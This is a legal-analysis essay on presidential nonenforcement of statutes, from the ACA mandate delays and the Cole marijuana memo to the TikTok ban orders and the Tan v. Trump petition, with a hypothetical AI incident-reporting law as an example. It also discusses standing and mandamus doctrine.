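Dellinger proposed an easier test for laws that limit the president's own powers. A president who considers such a law unconstitutional may disregard it unless convinced that the Court would disagree. His main precedent was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed a postmaster without the Senate approval that a statute required, and the Court struck the statute down. None of the nine justices, including the three who dissented, criticized Wilson for disobeying the statute before a court had ruled on it. According to Dellinger, every president since Eisenhower had signed at least one bill while announcing that he would not execute parts he considered unconstitutional.

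The danger is that presidents will find constitutional objections to laws they merely dislike. In a 1980 Justice Department opinion, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti accepted that he could refuse to carry out a law if it ordered him to jail the opposition party without trial. But he warned that a general policy of ignoring laws the executive thinks are invalid could upset the constitutional balance, because no other branch can execute them. *Myers* is also a favorable example for Dellinger, since Wilson's refusal harmed a man who could sue for his lost salary. A regulated company that benefits from a refusal has no reason to sue, so the courts may never settle whether the president was right.

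The Obama administration took a more restrained course in 2011. It told the courts that it considered the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, unconstitutional and would no longer defend it. But it kept applying the law until the Supreme Court ruled, so the people the law harmed could still challenge it in court.

### Deadlines that cannot be met: the employer mandate

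Sometimes a statute takes effect before the government or the people it regulates are ready. The Obama administration gave this reason for delaying the 2010 Affordable Care Act's employer mandate, which was due to start in 2014. The mandate required employers with at least 50 full-time workers to offer health coverage or face a payment to the government.

On July 2, 2013, the Treasury Department's *Continuing to Implement the ACA in a Careful, Thoughtful Manner* announced that employers and insurers would have an extra year to begin reporting on the coverage they provided. A week later, the department issued Notice 2013-45, which made the reports optional for 2014 and canceled the employers' payments for that year. Mark Mazur, the assistant secretary for tax policy, explained why delaying the reports meant canceling the payments in a letter published in Tax Notes' *Treasury Explains Employer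 Healthcare Mandate Delay* (2013). Employers owed the payment only if at least one of their full-time workers received a federal subsidy to buy insurance, and without the reports, the tax agency could not practically work out who owed what.

For legal authority, Mazur cited section 7805(a) of the tax code, which lets the Treasury write the rules needed to enforce it. He argued that administrations had long used this section to ease the introduction of new laws. In 2007, Congress changed the standards for people who prepare tax returns with immediate effect, but the Treasury applied the old standards for the rest of the year. The Treasury had also waived some reporting on deferred pay for 2005 through 2008, then extended the waiver until after it published final rules. These examples support his claim of an established practice, though the power to write enforcement rules does not obviously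 include the power to waive a tax for a year.

The administration delayed part of the mandate again in February 2014. According to Mondaq's summary of the new regulations, employers with 50 to 99 workers would not owe payments until 2016 if they certified that they had not laid people off to get below 100. This delay is harder to defend than the first. A lack of information about employers' coverage had justified the first delay, but these employers still had to report on their coverage for 2015.

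Congress was also able to act. Cooley's *The Obama Administration Delays Implementation of Several Key Affordable Care Act Provisions* (2013) noted that the House planned to vote within days on a bill to approve the employer delay. The House also planned to vote on delaying the separate requirement that individuals have insurance, which the administration had left in place. By acting alone, the administration could delay the employer requirement without bargaining over the individual delay, which it opposed.

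### Federal restraint on marijuana

Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana in November 2012, despite the federal ban. In August 2013, Deputy Attorney General James Cole responded with *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement* (Cole, 2013), which gave federal prosecutors eight priorities, including keeping the drug away from minors, criminal gangs and states that still prohibited it. Prosecutors would generally leave other cases to the states, on the expectation that states legalizing marijuana would regulate it strictly.

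A 2009 memo had advised prosecutors against focusing on patients who followed state medical marijuana laws. Cole went further, telling prosecutors not to treat a business's size or profit motive alone as a sign that it threatened federal priorities. This made it much safer to open a large marijuana company. But he also told prosecutors to judge each case on its facts, and he warned that neither his memo nor any state law provided "a legal defense to a violation of federal law". Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew Cole's memo in January 2018, according to Harris Sliwoski's *Cole Memo (II)*.

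Congress endorsed part of this restraint. In December 2014, it barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, and it repeatedly renewed the ban. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) that the department therefore could not spend money prosecuting people who fully complied with those laws. The court added that their conduct was still a crime and could be prosecuted later if Congress restored the money. The ban did not cover recreational sales, where Cole had made his largest concession. Critics can reasonably object that he let an illegal industry grow for years without Congress voting to allow it.

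### The argument in the TikTok orders

In his *Federal Register* order of January 2025, Trump relied on different grounds, citing the president's "unique constitutional responsibility" for national security and foreign policy. The strongest version of this argument is that only a president can negotiate for the United States, and that shutting TikTok down during talks over its future could have ruined them. Trump did eventually obtain a sale. A 1990 Justice Department opinion provides some precedent for protecting negotiations. It concluded that the president could ignore part of a foreign relations bill that interfered with his exclusive power to conduct them.

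But the TikTok law left President Trump free to negotiate with anyone. It regulated what private companies could do in the American market, which is clearly within Congress's power. Dorf on Law compares Trump's order to President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court overturned, and finds Trump's order harder to justify. A president's claim to power is weakest when he acts against a statute, and this statute specified when the president could postpone the ban.

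A defender could reply that the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law only against a free speech challenge and never considered whether it infringed presidential power. Dellinger's easier test might then apply. But Bondi's letters did not explain how a ban on hosting an app interfered with the president's duties. Goldsmith objected in Executive Functions that her reasoning would cover many hundreds of statutes that touch on foreign relations or national security.

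The administration also made much stronger promises than Cole had made.

| | Employer mandate | Marijuana | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | Reporting system not ready | Limited resources and state regulation | National security and foreign policy |
| Promise to those affected | No payments for 2014 | None, and prosecution remained possible | No violation had occurred, and the government gave up its claims against some companies |
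| Duration | One year, then longer for mid-sized employers | August 2013 to January 2018 | One year, under five orders |

In *TikTok Schadenfreude* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Josh Blackman doubts that such distinctions matter. He concedes that Trump may have gone further than Obama but argues that the TikTok orders would have been inconceivable without Obama's example. The comparison is fair for the employer mandate, since the Treasury also promised in advance that a whole class of employers would not have to pay. It is less convincing for marijuana, because Cole never told anyone that selling it was legal.

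### Holding back a rule that misfires

The argument from practical necessity is especially strong for fast-moving technology, because a rule can become harmful before Congress can amend it. Suppose the Incident Act required developers to publish each incident report within 15 days. A developer discovers a flaw that lets anyone extract cyberattack instructions from its model, and fixing it will take a month. Publishing on time would tell attackers about the flaw before it was fixed. The attorney general could announce that the government would not sue over a late report in such cases, and could ask Congress to change the deadline.

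A short delay of this kind would resemble the Treasury's first postponement of the employer mandate. It would address a specific defect, leave the rest of the law in force and end once Congress or the agency had fixed the problem. Few people would want officials to enforce the deadline despite the defect.

However, a president could use the same power against a rule that works as intended. Trump suspended the TikTok ban although it was not defective. It was meant to make companies stop serving the app until ByteDance sold it. A president hostile to the Incident Act could call any costly reporting duty a defect and keep renewing the delay, and *Heckler* would make that decision hard to challenge in court.

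## The case that refusing to enforce a whole law is unlawful

Critics of the TikTok orders argue that Trump used a power that Parliament took from the English kings in 1689 and the American founders chose not to give presidents. Most accept that officials must choose which cases to pursue, but they object when a president stops enforcing a valid law entirely or tells people in advance that they may break it.

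### The suspending and dispensing powers

English monarchs once claimed two powers over statutes. The suspending power let them set a law aside for everyone, and the dispensing power let them excuse particular people from it in advance. *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (Price, 2014) explains that people broadly accepted both powers while Parliament met rarely, because someone had to adjust laws when circumstances changed.

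In the 1680s, James II used these powers to let Catholics and Protestant dissenters hold offices that statutes closed to them. A court upheld the dispensing power only after he had replaced half the judges. When seven bishops denied that he could suspend laws, he had them prosecuted for seditious libel, but a jury acquitted them in 1688.

After William and Mary replaced James, Parliament outlawed both powers in the Bill of Rights. It declared that the Crown could not suspend "Laws or the Execution of Laws" without Parliament's consent. Price cites the reference to execution to answer a possible defense, that a president who stops enforcing a statute has not suspended it because its text remains in force.

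Six American states had similar bans in their constitutions by 1787. The delegates who drafted the federal Constitution that year unanimously rejected a proposal to let the president suspend laws. Early drafts gave the president a power to execute the laws, but the drafters replaced that power with the duty in the Take Care Clause.

Price knows of no evidence from the time, however, that the drafters meant the clause to abolish the two royal powers, although one delegate, James Wilson, later read it that way. The First Congress also left a ban on suspending laws out of the American Bill of Rights, even though several states had asked for one. Price thinks its members considered the ban unnecessary. Even the Constitution's opponents, who often compared the presidency to a monarchy, never claimed that presidents would have these powers.

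### *Smith* and *Kendall*

*United States v. Smith* (1806) was an early test. Prosecutors charged a man with organizing a private military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. The defendant replied that the president had secretly authorized it, and he wanted senior officials to testify. Justice William Paterson, who presided over the trial, ruled that their testimony was irrelevant. He wrote that a president could end a prosecution or pardon an offender but could not "authorize a person to do what the law forbids".

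The full Supreme Court took a similar view in *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the mail contractors' case. A Treasury official, authorized by an act of Congress, had awarded the contractors about $161,500, but Postmaster General Amos Kendall credited them with only about $122,100. The contractors complained to President Andrew Jackson, who referred the dispute to Congress. The Senate concluded that Kendall should comply, but he still refused to credit the rest. His lawyers argued that only the president could direct him, because the Constitution made the president responsible for executing the laws. The Court answered that this would give the president "a dispensing power" that had no support in any part of the Constitution.

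*Kendall* supports the critics less than this language suggests. The justices called the payment "purely ministerial", meaning that Congress had left Kendall nothing to decide. Suing a company usually requires judgment about the evidence and the importance of the case, so the decision does not show that an attorney general must sue. *Smith* is closer to the TikTok dispute, because the defendant claimed a president's permission to break a law, but it was a single justice's ruling at trial.

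### Price's test

Price does not think a president must enforce every law against every violator. No legislature can foresee all the cases its laws will cover. The founders also separated lawmaking from enforcement partly so that someone independent of Congress would decide whether a particular person deserved punishment.

Price therefore proposes two presumptions: officials may spare a particular violator if they think punishment would be unjustified on the facts or unfair, but they may not exempt a whole category for policy reasons or license violations in advance. Promising in advance not to enforce a law removes its deterrent effect, and exempting a category replaces the statute with a narrower one that Congress did not pass. Either would give the president what he calls a "second veto" over any law, however old.

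Congress can override both presumptions. It can let a president suspend a law if it does so clearly, so a president who properly used the Incident Act's waiver clause would pass Price's test. Congress can also order officials to prosecute, except when they believe the accused is innocent. This contradicts Kavanaugh's view that Congress cannot require prosecutions. Price cites a 1791 statute that took away prosecutors' freedom to ignore violations reported by informants. Apparently neither Congress nor President Washington saw a constitutional problem with it, though no reported court decision tested the point.

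Price gives officials more room in areas such as drug and immigration law, where Congress has prohibited far more conduct than officials could ever pursue. They may rank whole groups of cases by importance there, but they should still aim to carry out the statute with the resources they have, not to correct a policy they dislike.

### Marijuana, immigration and health care

Price thought Cole's 2013 marijuana memo could "just barely" be defended, because Cole did not promise to leave growers alone. Price would have rejected the firm commitment that state officials and marijuana advocates wanted.

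The Obama administration's 2012 program, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), failed Price's test. Immigrants who had entered the country illegally as children could apply for permission to work and a renewable two-year promise that the government would not try to deport them. Price agreed that officials could have made these immigrants their lowest priority. He objected to the promise because it removed the risk of deportation for a group that the immigration statutes plainly covered.

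Price argued that the health-care delays were also unlawful. Even if the Treasury could not easily identify employers who broke the employer mandate, it could have left them at risk of penalties instead of promising to collect none.

A second delay resembled the TikTok letters more closely. In late 2013, insurers were canceling plans that did not meet the Affordable Care Act's new coverage standards. The health department announced that certain existing plans "will not be considered to be out of compliance" for about nine more months. Yet Congress had ordered the department to enforce the standards wherever a state did not.

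Price considers the TikTok orders worse than any of these. In a radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Constitutional law professor discusses exemption of tech companies from TikTok ban* (2025), he said that Obama's officials had at least described DACA as revocable and the health-care delays as help with a transition, but that Trump had refused to give effect to an entire statute because he disagreed with it.

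### Goldsmith's argument

Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department official under George W. Bush, accepts that presidents have very wide enforcement discretion and that nobody has found a clear limit to it. He argued in Executive Functions that the TikTok orders exceeded any plausible limit, because the administration did not claim to lack resources or have more urgent cases.

When Attorney General Bondi's letters came out two weeks later, Goldsmith concluded that they went far beyond nonenforcement because they gave companies permission to do what the statute prohibited. He described this in Executive Functions as close to "a retroactive and prospective civil pardon power". A real pardon covers only offenses already committed, but the letters also covered future conduct.

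Goldsmith pointed out that conservative originalists, who interpret the Constitution by its original meaning, had long denied that presidents have a dispensing power. He cited Josh Blackman's congressional testimony, a book by Michael McConnell, and an article by John Yoo and Robert Delahunty. Yoo and Delahunty argued in their 2013 critique of Obama's immigration policy that a president must enforce every valid statute "in all situations and cases", though a lack of money can excuse a failure to do so. Price, whose view is less strict, replied that the Constitution does not require the president to be a robot.

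Those who agree on this premise are not equally alarmed about TikTok. Blackman reacted mainly with schadenfreude toward Obama's defenders. But in *165. TikTok and the Dispensing Power*, Vladeck finds no basis for the letters in even the broadest versions of the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president controls the whole executive branch.

The best precedent for Bondi's foreign-affairs argument is probably *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, in which the Supreme Court let a president disregard a passport law that contradicted his policy on the status of Jerusalem. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argues that the Court limited that decision to the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign states, which the TikTok law did not affect.

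### "We will not sue" and "you have broken no law"

Suppose a developer fails to report a serious incident under the Incident Act. If the attorney general only promises not to sue, a later attorney general can still sue. But if the attorney general writes that no violation occurred, and has the power to make that true, a later attorney general has no violation to sue over.

This is why critics consider the second statement much more serious. Savage reported in *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* that the Obama administration never claimed DACA made anyone's presence in the country lawful. Price told him that presidents "don't have the power to change the law itself". If he is right, Bondi's "no violation" findings were wrong about the law, and the next administration can disregard them, though the companies may have a defense because they relied on them.

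Goldsmith told Savage that recent presidents had not "immunized" violations in advance. The health department's 2013 announcement makes that claim look too strong. Bondi still went further, because her assurances covered a whole statute and she tried to bind her successors.

Even a bare promise not to sue can protect violators. Price noted in 2014 that a government is unlikely to punish conduct it invited, and that evidence disappears while it waits. He has also argued that some promises should bind the government. In *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, he wrote that courts should be more willing to protect people who relied on Congress's ban on spending money against state medical marijuana programs. Congress could have changed the underlying law, so protecting them would not let a president override it. He added that the marijuana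 and DACA policies should become guarantees if they lasted long enough. That would give presidents a reason to keep an unlawful promise in place, since they could strengthen it by doing so.

### Low priority or refusal

Price admits that the difference between setting priorities and making policy is mostly one of "mindset", which outsiders can rarely observe. If the attorney general announces that the government will first pursue developers whose unreported incidents injured someone, that sets a priority, because every other late developer remains at some risk. Announcing that the government will never sue over a report less than 30 days late would make policy, because it effectively changes the Incident Act's deadline from 15 days to 45. Yet an official could defend that announcement too as a sensible use of a small staff.

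Some scholars think Price draws the line in the wrong place. Murray (2025) argues that individualized enforcement is largely a myth and that prosecutors have long refused to pursue whole categories of offenses. This weakens any claim that such refusals are new, but it does less damage to Price's account of federal law, which relies on the president's particular duty under the Take Care Clause and on the practice of early federal prosecutors. Price found that those prosecutors turned down many cases but generally not whole categories.

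In *DACA, Faithful Execution, and the Virtues of Transparency*, Shane objects that case-by-case discretion lets officials treat similar people differently without a good reason, whereas a published rule would tell everyone whether the law would be enforced against them. In *The Nuances of Prosecutorial Nonenforcement*, Parsh and Hessick (2025) likewise find that consistency can conflict with attention to individual circumstances. Price answers that clear exemptions relieve Congress of pressure to fix a bad law.

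Shane's objection is strong for DACA, because the government could not have deported all of the many people it affected. The objection is weak for the TikTok law, since the government could have treated the companies alike by suing them all.

### Silent neglect

A president could also stop enforcing a law without announcing it. Under George W. Bush, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a rule that exempted many changes to power plants from stricter pollution permits, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. For the next year and a half, the agency apparently had an internal policy of enforcing the Clean Air Act only where the invalid rule would have allowed enforcement. Price condemns this as a policy-based exemption for a favored industry, so his test also covers unannounced policies.

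But someone has to discover the policy first. If the agency had written nothing down and stopped opening cases, it could have blamed its budget. A test that depends on officials' reasons is easiest to apply when officials state them, so a careful administration has a reason to keep quiet. Velikonja proposes that agencies explain any large shift in enforcement, even where courts cannot review it, so that journalists and Congress can compare the explanation with what the agency does.

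Silence at least leaves some of the deterrent in place. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until they had Bondi's written assurances, and they might have waited much longer if the government had said nothing. Uncertainty about enforcement would do less to deter violations of the Incident Act, because a developer could hide an incident and reasonably expect nobody to find out.

### A duty that courts rarely enforce

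Price (2016) argues in *Law Enforcement as Political Question* that courts should stay out of enforcement decisions because courts are poorly suited to making them, not because the president has a right to make them freely. He also warned on The Volokh Conspiracy that a court that ordered a prosecution might compromise its neutrality toward the defendant.

That leaves compliance largely to the president's own lawyers and to Congress. With TikTok, the government's chief lawyer signed the letters. Goldsmith notes that Congress could have held hearings, threatened to withhold money or block nominees, or even considered impeachment, but it did nothing. Senator Josh Hawley said of Congress, "we don't have an enforcement arm of our own".

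Courts could still apply the rule later. In *Smith*, the judge ruled on the president's power because the defendant relied on it as an excuse. A future lawsuit over TikTok could raise the same question if a company relied on Bondi's letters. That gives companies a reason to be cautious about relying on a president's permission, although it did not stop TikTok's hosts from supporting the app.

### Where the two sides part

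Both sides accept that officials may drop individual cases, that they must set priorities when money is short, and that a president may use a waiver Congress has granted. The hard case is a president who could easily enforce a valid law but refuses because he thinks it is a bad one.

Kavanaugh's reasoning would allow a president to refuse to enforce a whole law, at least for prosecutions. Price would let a president show mercy in a single case, but not exempt everyone from a law out of disagreement with it.

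## Whether anyone can get a court to order enforcement

A federal court can order officials to carry out a law only if the challenger has standing and sues in time, the officials' decision is one that courts may review, and the law gives the officials a clear duty to take a particular step. A challenger who fails on any of these points loses, even if the officials are breaking the law. In *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court took no position on whether the government was obeying the immigration statutes, because it held that the states lacked standing.

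### Who can sue

The leading case on standing to demand a prosecution is *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973). Under a Texas law, parents who failed to support their children could be jailed for up to two years, but Texas courts did not apply the law to the fathers of children born outside marriage. An unmarried mother asked a federal court to stop the district attorney from citing that exclusion as a reason not to prosecute her child's father. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that she lacked standing.

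Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that the missing child support payments had harmed the mother. But a prosecution would only put the father in jail, and Marshall thought that whether he would then start paying was speculative. He added a broader rule that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that people generally assume the threat of punishment changes behavior. Marshall's rule survived, although the TikTok ban supports White on this point, since the threat of penalties was enough to make the app's hosts cut off service.

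In *Texas*, eight justices agreed that the states could not sue, but they disagreed about why. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, relied on Marshall's rule. The statutes said the government "shall" arrest certain immigrants, but Kavanaugh held that such a command does not by itself entitle anyone to enforce it in court. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought the states had shown a real injury, because they had spent more on policing and health care. In their view, the states lost because Congress had barred lower courts from issuing injunctions under these immigration laws, so a court could not order anything that would help them.

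Kavanaugh listed five situations in which the result might be different. Two have little to do with technology laws: people contesting their own selective prosecution, and policies on detaining immigrants already under arrest. The other three could help someone challenge nonenforcement of a law like the Incident Act.

- Congress might authorize a defined group of people, concretely harmed by weak enforcement, to sue the government, and authorize courts to order more prosecutions. Kavanaugh did not say that such a law would be constitutional, and he noted the government's view that it could infringe the president's powers.
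- The executive might wholly abandon its duty to enforce a statute. Texas and Louisiana had not argued this. The TikTok orders come closer, because Trump publicly stopped all enforcement of the law.
- A policy might give people benefits or a legal status as well as sparing them from enforcement. A challenger could argue that Attorney General Pam Bondi's letters did this when they told companies that they had broken no law.

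It is hard to challenge the government in court for not enforcing a law that protects everyone, because nobody stands out as the victim. If the government ignored the Incident Act, a resident worried about unreported incidents would have the same complaint as everyone else. Someone harmed by an AI model would have a concrete injury, but would still have to connect it to the government's inaction and show that a court order could help.

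Congress can reduce this difficulty by giving people a right to information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters complained that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, had not made the financial disclosures required of political committees. The commission dismissed their complaint. Congress had expressly allowed people to sue over such dismissals, and the Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that could help them decide how to vote, even though millions of other voters lacked it too. The Court did not decide whether AIPAC had to disclose anything.

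These limits apply to federal courts. Welty (2023), in *United States v. Texas and Discretion in Arrest and Prosecution*, points out that the *Texas* decision does not bind state courts hearing claims under state law. A state constitution may divide power differently, and state judges may be able to issue other kinds of orders. A lawsuit to make a state agency carry out a state AI law might therefore succeed where a similar federal lawsuit would fail.

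### Whether Congress can sue

In 2014, the House of Representatives sued the Obama administration over the Affordable Care Act. It argued that Congress had never appropriated the money for subsidies the administration was paying to insurers. It also challenged the Treasury's decision to delay the employer mandate beyond the date in the statute.

In *House of Representatives v. Burwell* (2015), Rosemary Collyer, a federal trial judge in Washington, let the House's spending claim proceed but dismissed its employer mandate claim. The Constitution gives Congress control over appropriations, so spending money without an appropriation injured the House as an institution. The employer mandate claim was about how the executive had carried out a statute. Collyer reasoned that if this were enough for standing, the House could sue the executive over almost any alleged departure from a law.

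Collyer ruled in 2016 that the payments were illegal, but she suspended her order while the administration appealed. The Trump administration stopped the payments in 2017 and the parties later settled, so the appeals court never decided whether she was right about standing. Individual legislators have an even weaker claim to standing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law that let the president cancel items of spending, despite their argument that the law reduced the value of their votes.

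By Collyer's reasoning, the House could sue a president who spent money on an AI office that Congress had refused to fund, but not one who left the Incident Act unenforced.

### A duty to take a particular step

A challenger who has standing must next overcome the presumption from *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review a refusal to enforce. It is easier to challenge an agency that has failed to write a rule, answer a petition or decide an application. The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires that action.

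The Supreme Court explained this requirement in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, was letting off-road vehicles damage possible wilderness areas in Utah. Congress had ordered the bureau to keep these areas suitable for preservation. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a challenger has to identify a discrete action that the agency must take, and this statute set a goal but left the bureau to decide how to reach it. The justices feared that without this requirement, judges would end up supervising the daily work of agencies.

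Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if Congress orders an agency to issue regulations within six months, a judge can order the agency to issue them but cannot dictate their content. So a court could make the Commerce Department define "serious incident" under the Incident Act, but could not require a broad definition. Challengers could later argue that a very narrow definition contradicted the statute.

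Even a law that commands an agency to sue may not let a judge order the suit. *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) involved the union election law that the Court discussed in *Heckler*. A defeated candidate for union office challenged the labor secretary's refusal to sue. The Supreme Court held that the secretary had to give the candidate a written statement of reasons, which a judge could review for irrationality. It did not decide whether a judge could also order the secretary to sue.

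### How long an agency may wait

Agencies often say they are still working on a required action, and courts then commonly apply the TRAC factors, a test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the time an agency takes must be reasonable and that a deadline set by Congress can indicate what is reasonable. Delay is less acceptable when it endangers people's health than when it costs them money. Judges also consider how badly the delay hurts people and what other work the agency would have to postpone to act sooner. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted in bad faith.

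In *TRAC*, the Federal Communications Commission had gone years without deciding whether telephone customers were owed refunds. The court asked for a schedule and kept the case open to monitor progress, but did not order the commission to decide at once.

A missed statutory deadline does not guarantee a court order either. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had regularly exceeded its 180-day limit for reviewing generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit refused to order faster decisions for the company that sued, because that would only have delayed other companies' applications. An understaffed Commerce Department could make a similar argument about its rule, though the argument would be less convincing if the Incident Act required only that rule.

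### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

In 1999, environmental groups and other organizations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act said the agency "shall" set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that, in its judgment, endanger public health or welfare. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it had no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did.

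In 2007, Massachusetts and other challengers won a five-to-four Supreme Court ruling against the EPA over its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The majority found that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastal land. It also relied on the right Congress had given challengers to contest the refusal in court, and on its view that states deserved "special solicitude". Gorsuch later wrote in his *Texas* opinion that lower courts should leave the idea of special solicitude "on the shelf", so other states may not be able to rely on it.

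On the merits, the Court held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants and that the agency could refuse to regulate them only for reasons connected to the statute. The agency could conclude that the gases were not dangerous, or that the science was too uncertain to tell, but it could not rely on the president's preference for dealing with climate change in other ways. The Court required the agency to give a new answer with lawful reasons, but did not order it to regulate.

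The challengers never got that answer from the administration they had sued. In December 2007, EPA officials emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases were dangerous, and White House officials declined to open the email. The agency then asked the public for comments instead of deciding. Under President Obama, it issued the finding in December 2009 and set its first greenhouse gas standards for cars the next year, more than a decade after the original petition. The second Trump administration began repealing the finding in 2025. The lawsuit established the agency's authority, but whether the agency used it still depended on who was president.

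In *Texas*, Kavanaugh said that *Massachusetts v. EPA* did not help the states, because that case was about a petition for a new rule and the states were demanding arrests. An AI law could therefore include a right to petition. If an Incident Act let people petition Commerce to widen the definition of "serious incident", and let them challenge a refusal, a court would have a specific decision to examine.

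### The Yucca Mountain license

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to approve or reject the application for the Yucca Mountain waste site, or four if it explained the delay in a written report. The Department of Energy applied in June 2008 but tried to withdraw its application in 2010, and the commission shut down its review.

Nuclear waste was sitting in South Carolina and Washington because no permanent site existed. The two states and other challengers sued for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring an official to perform a clear legal duty. The D.C. Circuit granted it 2–1 in *In re Aiken County* (2013). Kavanaugh wrote the main opinion, ten years before he ruled against the states in *Texas*. In the nuclear case, the law required a specific decision by a fixed deadline, and Congress had already appropriated at least $11.1 million for the work.

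The commission argued that it did not have enough money to finish, that Congress would probably not provide more, and that recent budgets showed Congress wanted the review to stop. Kavanaugh rejected all three arguments. He held that an agency must do as much as its money allows and cannot disobey an existing law because it expects Congress to stop funding it. Judge Raymond Randolph blamed the commission's former chairman, who he said had "orchestrated a systematic campaign of noncompliance", according to Power Magazine. The dissenting judge, Merrick Garland, thought the order was useless because the remaining money would pay for little more than unpacking the agency's boxes and repacking them.

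The challengers first sued in 2010, and a panel ruled in 2011 that they had sued too early. In August 2012, another panel agreed that the commission was breaking the law but held off on the order for another year to see whether Congress would change the law.

The commission complied, telling its staff in November 2013 to finish the safety report (NRC 2013). The staff completed it in January 2015. They found that the application met the safety rules, but that the Department of Energy still lacked rights to land and water, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015). The staff also published an environmental study that the department had declined to complete.

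But the licensing hearing never resumed. The agency's judges had accepted about 300 objections for argument before suspending the hearing in September 2011. The NRC notes that Congress has appropriated nothing for the review since fiscal year 2011, and the commission has never made the decision the statute required. The $11 million paid for a five-volume safety report, which was more than Garland had expected, but he was right that the order would not produce a decision on the license.

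### *Tan v. Trump*

The most direct attempt to enforce the TikTok law in court began on March 5, 2026, when Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, two software engineers in California, filed a petition against Trump and the attorney general. They filed it in the D.C. Circuit, as the law requires. Tan owns stock in Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube. Reid owns stock in Meta, which owns Instagram, and has used TikTok since 2024.

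In April, a former ByteDance employee joined them. He used the name John Doe because he feared that the Chinese government would retaliate against his family. Their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, submitted an amended petition that included Doe's account (Ballou 2026, *Procedural Motions*). The petitioners want the court to declare the five pauses, the failure to investigate and the sale unlawful, and to order the attorney general to investigate. They do not ask it to impose penalties on any company.

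#### The injuries

Tan and Reid say the government's actions helped TikTok at the expense of YouTube and Instagram, which lowered the value of their Alphabet and Meta stock. On the day Trump approved the plan for the sale, Alphabet's stock fell about 0.5% and Meta's about 1.5%, but stocks often move that much for unrelated reasons. The petition's own figures show that Alphabet's stock was 67% higher when the sale was completed than when the Supreme Court upheld the law a year earlier. It might have risen more if TikTok had shut down, but that would be hard to prove.

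The government's more basic objection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, is that any lost business would be an injury to Alphabet and Meta, and shareholders generally cannot sue over a company's injuries. Tan and Reid answer that courts have allowed shareholder lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The companies would be more natural plaintiffs, but Alphabet has a strong reason not to sue. Its subsidiary Google distributed TikTok while the ban was in force and relies on the government's promise not to penalize it.

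Reid's claim about his personal data is closer to what the law was meant to prevent. Doe says that ByteDance employees, including some in China, help design searches of American users' data and often receive the results. He also says that ByteDance and the joint venture share engineers, lawyers and internal software. If Doe is right, the two companies have the kind of relationship that the law prohibits. But he describes the data ByteDance can access as "aggregated", meaning combined from many users. Reid would have a stronger case if he could show that ByteDance had received his own name, location or viewing history. His other complaint, that TikTok has worked badly since the sale, has less to do with the law's purpose.

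Doe says that ByteDance sold its American business too cheaply, which reduced the value of his stock units in the company. According to the petition, the investor Frank McCourt's group had offered $20 billion, about $6 billion more than the buyers paid. Doe also lost his job and believes that he would have kept it if the two businesses had really separated. The government replies that ByteDance, not the president, dismissed him. His stock claim is also difficult because, if the court invalidated the sale, the ban could apply again and ByteDance might be worth even less. McCourt might have had a more direct injury, since the petition says that the vice president's office refused to consider his bid, but he is not part of the lawsuit.

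#### The duty to investigate

The petition's best argument about duty rests on the words "shall conduct investigations". The next paragraph of the statute says the attorney general "may" bring a lawsuit, so Congress evidently used "may" when it wanted to give a choice. An investigation is also a more specific step than protecting a wilderness, and ordering one would not require the court to choose whom the government sues.

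However, the statute doesn't specify when an investigation must happen or what it must include, and the government could argue that deciding what to investigate is part of enforcement discretion. The government could also cite Bondi's "no violation" letters. Even if the challengers won, a new investigation could end with the same finding.

Ballou added two broader claims, partly because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. He argues that Trump acted beyond his legal powers when he issued the pauses and approved the sale, and that courts have a general power to stop federal officials from breaking the law. These claims have the advantage of challenging Trump's actions as well as the government's failure to act, but Ballou still needs standing to bring them.

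#### The 90-day limit

The TikTok law gives challengers 90 days to sue, counted from the "action, finding, or determination" they object to. The government counts from September 25, 2025, when Trump determined that the planned sale would satisfy the law. The deadline would then have been December 24, and the petition would be 71 days late. Tan and Reid count from January 22, 2026, when the sale closed and Trump celebrated it on social media, which would mean they sued on day 42.

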